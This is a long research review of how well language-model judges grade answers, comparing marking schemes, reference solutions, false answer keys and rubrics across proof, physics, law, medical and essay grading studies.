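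Giving a weak judge more of the author's knowledge does not always improve its grading. With the reference solution alone, DeepSeek-R1's error fell by only 0.106, well within the margin of uncertainty, and it still gave 2.45 marks too many on average. Adding the solution to the scheme helped only o3. The other seven judges did slightly or clearly worse than with the scheme alone, and GPT-4o's gap to o3 widened again to 1.233.

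Ma and colleagues also found that o3's grading varied with its ability to solve the problem. On problems where its own proofs had earned 2 marks or fewer, it over-marked by an average of 1.4 when it had neither a solution nor a scheme. On problems it could solve, it was if anything too strict without them, giving 0.9 less than it did with them. One proof of a problem from the 2022 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, depended on an inequality that fails for some values. o3 identified the error and gave 1 mark when it had the solution and scheme, but without them it called the proof essentially correct and gave 7.

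All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025. Newer cheap models can solve more competition problems, so they should need the scheme less on these problems and more on harder ones.

### The objection that experts and judges shared a scheme

The experts who marked ProofBench had the same marking schemes as the judges. A scheme might therefore reduce a judge's error without improving its understanding of the proof, by showing it how the experts divided the marks. For example, if the scheme gives 2 marks for the pigeonhole step, the experts and the judge will both tend to give 2, even if 1 or 3 would have been just as reasonable.

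Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 a different scheme together with the reference solution. Its error was 0.964 with the original schemes, 1.156 with new ones from Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 1.196 with schemes o3 wrote itself. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also written the original schemes, using the same prompt, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the increase to 1.156.

With the solution alone, o3's error was 1.330. Adding the original schemes reduced it by 0.366, while adding the replacements reduced it by 0.174 and 0.134. Schemes that the experts had never seen therefore gave between a third and a half of the benefit. The rest probably came from using the same scheme as the experts. Ma and colleagues ran this test only on o3, so the share could be different for weak judges, which had more to gain.

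Sharing a scheme is not always a flaw in the experiment, because an examiner may want the judge to divide marks as a particular scheme does. But a judge that learns this division learns about the examiner's decisions, not about mathematics, and the transfer argument is about both kinds of knowledge. The experts could also consult an AI-generated assessment of each proof while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to those of model judges in every condition.

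### Why the answer was enough in one case and not in the other

The two studies seem to disagree. In Lin's examinations, the official answer provided almost all the benefit, and the criteria added nothing measurable. For proofs, the marking scheme reduced the error more than a complete solution did.

The likely reason is partial credit. Many examination questions ask for something short, and a judge that knows the official answer can see how much of it a response contains. But a proof can go wrong in many places, and a full solution doesn't show how many marks an incomplete one should get. For example, a response to the olympiad problem about polynomials might complete the reduction and the pigeonhole step and then stop. A judge with the reference solution can see that two steps are missing but could reasonably give 2, 3 or 4 marks, whereas the scheme specifies 3. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey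 of how people and models grade legal answers, makes the same point about sample solutions, which don't show how many points each step earns.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's results support the same conclusion. It wrote the ProofBench schemes from the reference solutions, so the schemes can't have contained much mathematics beyond what it could find in those solutions. Yet its error as a judge fell from 1.910 with the solutions to 1.142 with the schemes. The schemes mainly added a decision about how to allocate marks, which the experts had also used in their grading.

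*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tests the explanation more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded two sets of model-written olympiad proofs. The first set was 385 proofs from MathArena, a website that tests models on recent competitions. The second was 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers marked these 90 proofs on a four-point scale and converted the scores to marks out of 7. In the simplest condition, the judge saw only the problem and the proof. In the next, it also saw a reference solution chosen to resemble the proof. In the fullest, it broke the reference solution into steps, divided 7 points among them, and graded the proof by that scheme.

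| What the judge had | MathArena: MAE | MathArena: rank correlation | Shortlist: MAE | Shortlist: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| A similar reference solution as well | 2.27 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Points for the solution's steps as well | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

On MathArena, the solution provided only 6% of the total reduction in error but three quarters of the improvement in rank correlation. On the shortlist problems, the shares were 36% and nearly four fifths. The solution mainly helped the judge rank the proofs, and the points mainly helped it set the marks, as one would expect if partial credit explains the difference.

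Given only the problem and the proof, the judge could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave a mark below 3. Its average error on MathArena was 2.32, worse than the 1.87 it would have had by giving every proof the average human mark. Only the version with points had an error below 1.87.

The objection about shared schemes doesn't apply here, because human graders had marked the MathArena proofs without these rubrics. But the fullest version also used more model calls and a separate analysis of the solution. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Mahdavi and colleagues averaged repeated grades, which brought no consistent improvement in most versions. They did not test the points separately from the list of steps, so the list may account for part of the gain. A variant that gave points for reaching intermediate results, by whatever route, lowered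 the error further, to 1.26 on MathArena and 1.20 on the shortlist.

A university computer vision exam provides some evidence on the other side. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues had language models grade the code of 570 students on the 35-mark exam and compared the results with the average of two human graders. The full prompt contained the question, its rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the items to score. Removing the solution raised the error of Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, from 3.34 to 4.13, while removing only the breakdown lowered it to 3.22. For the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, tested on 100 students, the error was 1.23 with the full prompt, 1.63 without the solution and 1.25 without the breakdown.

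Removing the itemised breakdown did not hurt grading, which suggests that judges don't always need one to give partial credit. But the question's rubric stayed in the prompt and may have been enough to show what each part was worth. More importantly, and unlike in ProofBench, the solution still helped judges that had a rubric. Perhaps a marking scheme for a proof already repeats the main steps of the solution, while a rubric for a programming task can name the task's parts without showing working code. Flash-Lite's marks are consistent with this. They were on average 1.78 too low with the solution and 3.30 too high without it, which could mean that the judge missed more mistakes when it had no solution.

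### Schemes and sample solutions in German law exams

Law exams are a useful further test because their answers are long and earn partial credit but aren't mathematical. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models grade German law students' case solutions on the official scale from 0 to 18. Sixteen scripts came from a mock exam in public law and 71 from a take-home paper in criminal law. The models received either a minimal prompt, or instructions with a marking scheme, a sample solution or both.

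The researchers measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the public law scripts.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Marking scheme | Sample solution | Both |
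|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.073 | 0.628 | 0.538 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.596 | 0.399 | 0.470 | 0.361 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, performed close to chance with the minimal prompt. With the marking scheme, it agreed with the instructor better than GPT-5 did with the minimal prompt. Some of that gain may come from the instructions, which the minimal prompt also lacked. Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to chance whatever it received, and its gap to GPT-5 grew from 0.571 to 0.671 when both had the scheme. As with the proofs, the judges that could use the material gained most, and the weakest fell further behind.

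GPT-5 did better with the scheme than with the solution. The difference was larger in criminal law, where the figures were 0.557 with the scheme and 0.392 with the solution. Al Zubaer and colleagues attribute this to structure. The sample solution was more detailed and included notes on how to treat mistakes, but the scheme gave the number of points for each element. This is consistent with the partial-credit explanation.

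The criminal law result is also less open to the objection about shared schemes. The human graders used the instructor's sample solution, and a legal expert wrote the scheme only later, from the instructor's guidance. If sharing materials with the graders were all that mattered, the sample solution should have helped more than the scheme. But in public law, the instructor graded the scripts with the same scheme.

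The scheme beat the sample solution for only 15 of the 27 models in public law and 16 in criminal law, and many of the differences are tiny. The scheme's advantage is clearest among the models that grade well.

GPT-5.1 is the real exception. With the minimal prompt, it agreed with the instructor in public law about as well as GPT-5 did, but each addition to the prompt lowered its agreement, and using both lowered it most. In criminal law its agreement fell from 0.181 to 0.086. Random variation between runs is too small to explain this. A lack of general ability doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both improved in public law with the same materials. The transfer argument assumes that a judge will use a key properly, but some judges ignore the key or trust it too much. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a scheme that helps one model will help its successor.

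The public law figures are especially uncertain because they come from 16 scripts from a single case. Nagl also describes evidence from 205 scripts across four final exams at US law schools. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric, though in the latter case the judge and the human grader were again using the same scheme.

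### General and question-specific criteria

None of these experiments compares an answer key with criteria that only name qualities. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, comes closer, with a test on HealthBench that used judges of several sizes from the Qwen family. The judges had to tell good responses to medical questions from bad ones in four conditions:

- with no rubric, in which case they gave a single score
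- with five general criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following
- with 37 more specific criteria that many questions share
- with the criteria that physicians had written for the question

A judge with a rubric checked each criterion separately, and the response with more points won. Judges were consistently most accurate with the question-specific criteria, and they were also more accurate with the shared criteria than with no rubric. With the coarser criteria, the judges often marked both responses satisfactory, which produced many ties.

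In one HealthBench question, a user in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do about complications. One of the physicians' criteria awards 7 points for advising the user to raise the hips and not push the umbilical cord back if it slips out first. A judge with no knowledge of obstetrics can check for this advice. If it were asked only whether the response is accurate, it would need that knowledge to determine whether pushing the cord back is dangerous, and it might pass a confident response that recommended doing so.

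The test was easier than most real grading, though. Physicians wrote the good responses, while Dhole produced the bad ones by having a model follow the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such a response can be fluent and sensible but miss the point, so it will clearly fail criteria written for the actual question. Those criteria might work less well on a response that covers everything expected but gets one dose wrong. The number of criteria also varied between conditions, and a longer list produces fewer ties even if each item is no more informative. The physicians' criteria also mix the two forms, since some still require judgment.

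General criteria can work well when something else supplies the answer. Nagl reports that when a judge was given only a general description of correctness, its grades of legal answers correlated with experts' at 0.02 to 0.08. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, the judge applies ten general criteria but can also compare each answer with a reference solution. Its grades correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Nagl attributes the difference to task-specific content. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different questions and experts, but it suggests that a weak judge can apply a criterion about quality if the prompt contains the facts it needs.

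## Whether judges follow the answer key they are given

The transfer argument holds only if judges use the key they are given. Researchers have tested how closely judges follow keys by giving them false ones.

### False solutions to physics questions

Yeadon and colleagues used 1,151 physics questions with published solutions. Of these, 350 came from the GCSE, 370 from A-levels, which pupils in England take at about 18, and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had answered all the questions for an earlier study. Three human markers at Durham University graded the answers, and the majority mark became the standard. By that standard, 652 answers deserved full marks.

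Five models then marked every answer under three conditions: without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. To make the false solutions, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 change each correct solution by introducing a factor-of-ten error, flipping a sign, replacing a zero with another number, picking a different multiple-choice option or doubling the main figure. The formatting stayed the same, so the result still looked like an ordinary solution.

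The table gives each judge's mean absolute error as a share of the available marks and its rank correlation with the human marks. The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: correct | Error: false | Rank: no solution | Rank: correct | Rank: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
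| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The correct solution cut the committee's error by about a third. The false one raised it to two and a half times its level with no solution, and every judge would have been more accurate without it. For comparison, individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 0.051 on average.

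The judges received the same prompt with the false solutions as with the correct ones, so only the solution can explain the difference between 0.083 and 0.316. The prompt included instructions to compare the response with the solution, to be strict and not to invent criteria. It also included an instruction to credit "an alternative correct method not shown in the solution" if it was clearly correct. That instruction evidently did not protect correct answers, though it covers a different method and doesn't mention a different result. The comparison with judges given no solution is less controlled, because their prompt was about scientific correctness and did not include an instruction to be strict.

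On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, a judge can only err by taking marks off. When the answer key contained false solutions, the judges took off about 29% to 60% of the marks on average. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

The correct solution didn't help with these 652 answers either. The committee's error on them was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. All of the benefit came from the other 499 answers, where the published figures imply that the error fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

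The same imbalance appears in cases where all five judges disagreed with the humans. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero. With the correct solution, that number fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Although these counts are small, they suggest that a key helps judges catch wrong answers more than it helps them recognise right ones.

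One of the two remaining false acceptances shows how much judgment can go into matching. The problem was to find the force on the cork of a wine jug, and the solution was 5,760 newtons. The response reached about 5,882 newtons by a faulty calculation, and all five judges accepted it. The 2% difference could come from rounding or from bad physics, and the key doesn't include a tolerance.

### Why the ranking held up better than the marks

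The false solutions lowered the committee's rank correlation only from 0.849 to 0.772. This is probably because judges using a false key mark down correct answers but rarely credit wrong ones, which seldom contain the same altered figure. If two of the five judges still credit a correct one-mark answer, the committee gives it 0.4, which is far too low but still ranks it above a wrong answer that gets 0. Averaging seems to help, because the committee ranked the answers better than any individual judge did.

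The study has only one answer per question, so the ranking compares answers to different questions. It doesn't show whether a judge with a false key could rank several answers to the same question, which judges often have to do when their scores are used as training rewards.

Disagreement among judges can also signal errors. When the judges had no solution, the 20% of questions on which the five models disagreed most contained 59% of the committee's total error, so a human could remove more than half of the error by re-marking only those questions. Yeadon and colleagues didn't test this with false solutions. Disagreement would probably be a weaker signal there, because a shared false key can lead all the judges to the same mistake, as it did on the five unanimous zeros.

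### Keys that contradict what the judge believes

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often disregard a key they have reason to think is false. They tested 13 judges on four sets of short factual questions, replacing the true answer to each question with a false one in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set, while a plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For example, the true answer to a question about the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon. The plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, and the random swap was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.

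The researchers then wrote one response with the true answer and one with the false answer, and had the judges grade both against each key. They counted a verdict as correct if it followed the key, so with Lehmann as the key, a judge was supposed to reject Buffon and accept Lehmann. Following a wrong key therefore counts as a success here and as an error in the physics study.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, graded 98.5% of the responses to science questions correctly with the true key and 49.8% with a randomly swapped key. Each figure averages two kinds of verdict, which the table shows separately.

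| Judge | Plausible key: rejects the true answer | Plausible key: accepts the matching false answer | Random key: rejects the true answer | Random key: accepts the matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 60.5% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 40.8% | 97.3% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 63.4% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.2% | 97.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |

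GPT-5 followed almost every key, even absurd ones. With random keys, GPT-4o usually rejected both responses, as if an answer had to match the key and also be true. For example, when the key for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was "Bing Russell", GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked a response naming Bing Russell incorrect. Qwen-2.5-72B made the opposite mistake with plausible keys, accepting nearly all the false answers but rejecting fewer than half of the true ones.

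Several results suggest that the judges' own beliefs caused their resistance to false keys. The resistance nearly disappeared when the false key matched the judge's own answer. It was stronger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and stronger when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. Larger models did not consistently resist less.

A weak judge is more likely to face the reverse situation, where the key is correct and the judge's own answer is wrong. On one set of 1,000 questions, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a different answer from the correct key 453 times. Yet with that key in the prompt, it accepted 99.3% of the responses that matched the key. Some of the 453 differences may be only in wording, but the judge clearly did not grade by its own answers.

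Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at rejecting wrong answers. Given the true key, it failed to reject 36% of the plausible false answers in the same set and 53% of those to science questions. It had not endorsed any of these answers as correct when Lee and colleagues asked it directly. GPT-4o failed to reject only 1% in each set. A small enough model, then, does not reliably compare a response with a stated answer, even when nothing contradicts the key.

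### Reconciling deference and resistance

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The physics answers included many true ones but probably very few that repeated the altered figure in the false solution. The physics study could therefore show how judges treat a true answer when the key is false, but not how they treat an answer that matches the false key. Most of the judges in Lee and colleagues' study also deferred to false keys when grading true answers. When the keys were plausible, 11 of the 13 rejected most of the true answers to science questions. They resisted a false key mainly when a response repeated it. A judge that rejects both true answers and answers that match the false key, as GPT-4o often did, would look purely deferential in the physics study.

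Whether judges follow a false key also depends on how plausible it is. On science questions, all 13 judges accepted most of the answers that matched a plausible false key, but 10 of the 13 accepted fewer than half of those that matched a random one. A doubled number in a physics solution is more like a plausible swap than a random one, because nobody can see that it is wrong without doing the calculation.

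The prompts also differ. Lee and colleagues' template defines a correct answer as one that contains the information in the key and doesn't contradict it. The physics prompt allowed alternative methods, and many of the physics answers included working that could earn partial credit. These differences may explain why the physics judges took off only 29% to 60% of the marks, while GPT-5 rejected 96% of the true answers.

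Newer models do not always resist false keys better, even though they know more. GPT-5 followed them most closely of all, and its successor GPT-5.2 was among the most deferential judges in the physics study. Reasoning has mixed effects, but models trained to reason before they answer tended to follow the key more. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B accepted 94.4% of the science answers that matched a random key, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary version. With false physics solutions, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 0.391, compared with 0.369 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

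Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step had a different effect. DeepSeek-V3.2's error with false physics solutions fell to 0.253, and its error without a solution fell from 0.185 to 0.108, so it was probably checking more of the physics itself. On the science questions, random keys lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 66.2 with it, while plausible keys lowered it by 22.0 points without and 17.8 with. Written reasoning may lead a judge to rely more on its own knowledge, which helps when the key is wrong but does harm if the judge is mistaken. This interpretation is based on results from only a few models.

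Instructions can make a judge follow the key more closely, but they don't ensure that it will. When Lee and colleagues also told GPT-4o that the key might differ from its own knowledge and that it had to grade by the key alone, the loss from random keys on science questions fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points.

Whether a judge should follow a key it disagrees with depends on whether the judge or the key's author is more likely to be right. An expert's key is meant to override a weak judge's own answer, but a strong judge that follows a carelessly written key applies the author's mistakes to every response it grades. The evidence suggests that judges are most likely to resist keys that look absurd and worst at catching the errors authors are most likely to make, such as a slipped decimal point or a wrong sign, so an author can't rely on the judge to proofread the key.

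### Naming an error and still giving the marks

A judge can also accept the key, find the student's error and still award marks that the key does not allow. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems. The reference solutions show cumulative marks, so a label of "3 points" after a step means that a student earns three points if everything up to there is correct. The researchers also had language models write 224 answers to the same problems, and experts marked both sets.

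| Judge | Student answers: exact match | Student answers: off by 2 or more | Model answers: exact match | Model answers: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

An ambiguous rubric doesn't explain these errors. When a second person marked 50 of the student answers with the same rubric, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two or more.

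One student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so the rest of the answer concerned the wrong function. The expert gave the answer 2 marks out of 14, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 11. Gemini labelled the mistake a "Major Error" but gave credit for later steps that would have been right if the simplification had been. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question. Examiners elsewhere often allow this kind of credit, known as error carried forward, but the expert applying this rubric did not.

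Another student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first few terms, and later left the first term out of a sum. Gemini identified both mistakes and took off one mark for the incomplete check and three for the missing term. It gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Gemini's marks were off by two or more on 64 student answers, which Mao and colleagues sorted by cause. In 26 cases the disagreement was over how heavily to penalise an error, in 20 over a gap in the logic, and in 18 over skipped steps or presentation. If Gemini often detects an error but penalises it too lightly, more checking should not help much. Telling it to verify each step before scoring in fact raised the share of marks off by two or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Showing it two marked answers to the same problem lowered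 the share only to 26.0%.

The prompt probably contributed to the judges' generosity. It explained the cumulative marks, but it also listed solution approach and clarity as criteria, called for partial credit, and ended with an instruction to credit correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved". A judge could interpret these as permission to depart from the rubric. The study doesn't include a prompt that forbids credit after the first error, so it is unclear how much of the generosity would remain under such a prompt.

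All four judges graded the model-written answers more accurately than the students' answers. ProofBench and the physics questions use model-written responses, so their results may overstate how well judges apply a key to answers written by people.

### Five judges with one rubric

If a rubric determined the scores, changing the judge would hardly matter. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the medical questions and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, changing only the judge whose ratings served as the reward. They scored the five trained models on the English part of HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini, then rescored four of them with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had not served as a training judge.

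| Judge during training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The model scored 0.257 before training, so training with the best judge raised its score about twice as much as training with the worst. GPT-4o-mini may have ranked first partly because it was grading a model it had trained, since that model's score fell by 0.031 under the independent grader. But the spread between judges did not shrink.

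The confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. The effect also looks weaker in science. Liu and colleagues tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and averaged the scores over ten orderings of the answer options. Models trained with the five judges scored between 36.1% and 38.4%, and most of the intervals overlapped.

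In the training logs, judges given the same criterion sometimes rated the same response very differently. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. Across four training runs with two judges each, the researchers set aside the quarter of responses on which the judges disagreed most. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher of the two ratings to 99.6% of them.

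By contrast, the choice of judge made almost no difference to the marks in Lin's study of Taiwanese examinations. This may be partly because Lin measured marks directly, while Liu and colleagues measured their effect after 100 training steps, which could magnify small differences. But a gap between 4.99 and 1.96 is not small, and the form of the verdict is a more likely cause. Lin's judges had official answers and awarded marks out of a stated total. The judges in the training study saw a list of criteria without weights and returned one rating for overall quality, so each had to decide how much a violated criterion should lower the rating.

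An explicit criterion therefore doesn't determine the score unless the penalty for failing it is also fixed. If the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion and a formula combined them, the bone marrow response would lose the same number of points with any judge that noticed the violation. Liu and colleagues did not train with separate verdicts, so we can't tell from their results how much this would reduce the spread in scores.

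## What criteria about quality leave to the judge

In the bone marrow example, the rubric stated the right conclusion and left only the size of the penalty to the judge. Criteria such as "the reasoning is valid" and "the answer is complete" leave much more to the judge, who has to know the facts of the subject, think of what could be missing, and decide how much error or omission to tolerate.

### Facts, omissions and thresholds

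A question about company accounts might ask for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting a stake in another company. Broadly, the cost method is for small stakes, the equity method for stakes that bring influence, and consolidation for stakes that bring control. A response might illustrate the equity method with a company that owns 30% of a firm. In the example, the firm earns £10 million and pays £4 million in dividends, and the response gives the owner's reported income as £1.2 million.

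This is wrong because under the equity method the owner reports its share of the profit, £3 million. The response used the dividends, as the cost method does. A judge that doesn't know the difference will pass the response for accuracy, and probably for valid reasoning too, because the arithmetic is correct and the conclusion follows from the premise.

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing in the text draws attention to it. Suppose a response explains accounting consolidation but doesn't mention that the owner of 80% of a firm must show the other shareholders' 20% separately. A judge might know this rule if asked about it but not think of it while reading. If a full answer has ten points and the judge can think of only six, it will overlook a missing point 40% of the time on average. To apply the criterion "the reasoning is valid", the judge needs a similar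 list of the steps that require justification.

A judge that detects the omission still needs a threshold for completeness. It might accept the answer as complete enough for a general reader, or reject it as incomplete for an accountant. A judge that lacks the facts, or a list of what the answer should include, mostly makes false acceptances because it finds nothing wrong. A threshold that differs from the author's can cause either false acceptances or false rejections.

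Even experts who know the facts often disagree about the mark. Nagl describes 15 scripts from a German mock law exam, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. Averaging several graders' marks helps with this kind of disagreement. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. But averaging doesn't help when every judge lacks the same fact, because judges that all accept the £1.2 million will agree on the wrong verdict.

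### Grading what the judge cannot answer

The accounting question comes from the data for *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), which found that judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. Later tests had similar results. In ProofBench, o3 gave overly high marks to proofs of problems it couldn't solve, and Lin's judges graded more generously when they weren't given the official answers.

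For legal answers, Nagl finds that the evidence contradicts the validity of judges given general criteria, but at least partly supports the validity of judges given a reference answer or a question-specific rubric.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports results from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human grades. These results are consistent with missing legal knowledge causing the disagreement, but they don't establish it.

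A judge that can supply the knowledge does much better. Yeadon and colleagues had five recent models mark answers to 771 Durham University exam questions without the solutions, which the university doesn't release. The models' rankings still had a correlation above 0.6 with those of the people who had set the questions. On 1,400 scientific plots, the rank correlation was above 0.83. Marking without a key can therefore work, but how well depends on the judge and the task.

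### The physics essays

Essays were the exception in the same study. The models marked 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Without help, they were harsher than the human markers and their marks varied more. This harshness is a threshold error, and it shows that judges without a key aren't always too generous.

Yeadon and colleagues then tried adding marking guidance, but this did not improve the models' ranking of the scripts. They also showed the models example essays with marks. This brought the models' average mark close to the human average and made their marks vary less than the human marks did, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. The models seem to have learned from the examples what marks are typical, but not how to tell which essays should receive them.

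The human markers barely agreed with one another, so the models' weak agreement with them doesn't show that models can't judge essays. Random variation in the human marks limits how well any judge can match them. If only 5% of the variation in those marks reflected real differences in quality, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. With 55 scripts, a correlation of that size is hard to distinguish from zero.

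The essays therefore can't show whether the models recognised good physics writing. But the guidance didn't make the models rank the scripts as these markers did, and scored examples improved the distribution of marks without improving the ranking.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

If quality is hard to put into criteria, graders might do better without them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer read one answer at each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs.

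| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order, with ties counted as half | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment, because they pool the work of about 17 lawyers per task and pooling magnifies a modest advantage. If 17 independent votes are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right more than 90% of the time. If each vote is right 54% of the time, the majority is right less than two thirds of the time.

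When grading with rubrics, the lawyers had a list written by legal experts for each task, with points for substance, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented material. When comparing, they had no list, but they had a second answer to the same task. A second answer replaces part of the list, because it can reveal what the other leaves out. It also removes most of the need for a threshold, because the lawyer only has to decide which answer is better, not whether either is good enough. But it doesn't supply the facts, so if both answers report £1.2 million under the equity method, comparing them won't expose the mistake. The lawyers could draw on their own knowledge of the law, which a weak judge can't do.

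The lawyers may have preferred longer answers, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues checked this with 300 comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. If that applied to all the comparisons, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. But the estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also affect the rubric scores, and a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions.

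The rubrics may also have measured something other than the six qualities. In about three quarters of the comparisons between levels on a single criterion, the answers received the same points. If an excellent and an intermediate answer both contain a required clause, a criterion for that clause should give both credit. The rubrics would then measure required content well but nuance poorly. The experiment can't show whether nuance or required content matters more, because its only standard of quality is the instructions to Claude.

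Eight model judges also put more pairs in the intended order when comparing answers than when scoring them with a rubric. With GPT-5.4, the rubric's deductions were part of the problem. Better answers earned more points but also lost more. Removing the deductions substantially improved the ranking but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

Comparing answers produces a ranking, but it doesn't score each answer or list what was wrong with it. Nagl accepts that the lawyers ranked answers better by comparing them, but still recommends rubrics for legal exams because a candidate can contest a verdict on a stated criterion.

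### One prompt or many

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, offers another argument for leaving more to the judge. It concludes that giving a judge the whole rubric in one prompt works better than more elaborate methods. Two of the alternatives split up the grading. In one, used for pupils' essays and responses to harmful requests, a model broke the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In the other, used for biology answers and records of AI agents ordering DNA, the judge checked one item at a time. The table gives the average error, as a share of the scale, for three of the five judges.

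| Task | GPT-4.1: whole | GPT-4.1: split | GPT-4o mini: whole | GPT-4o mini: split | Claude 3.5 Haiku: whole | Claude 3.5 Haiku: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
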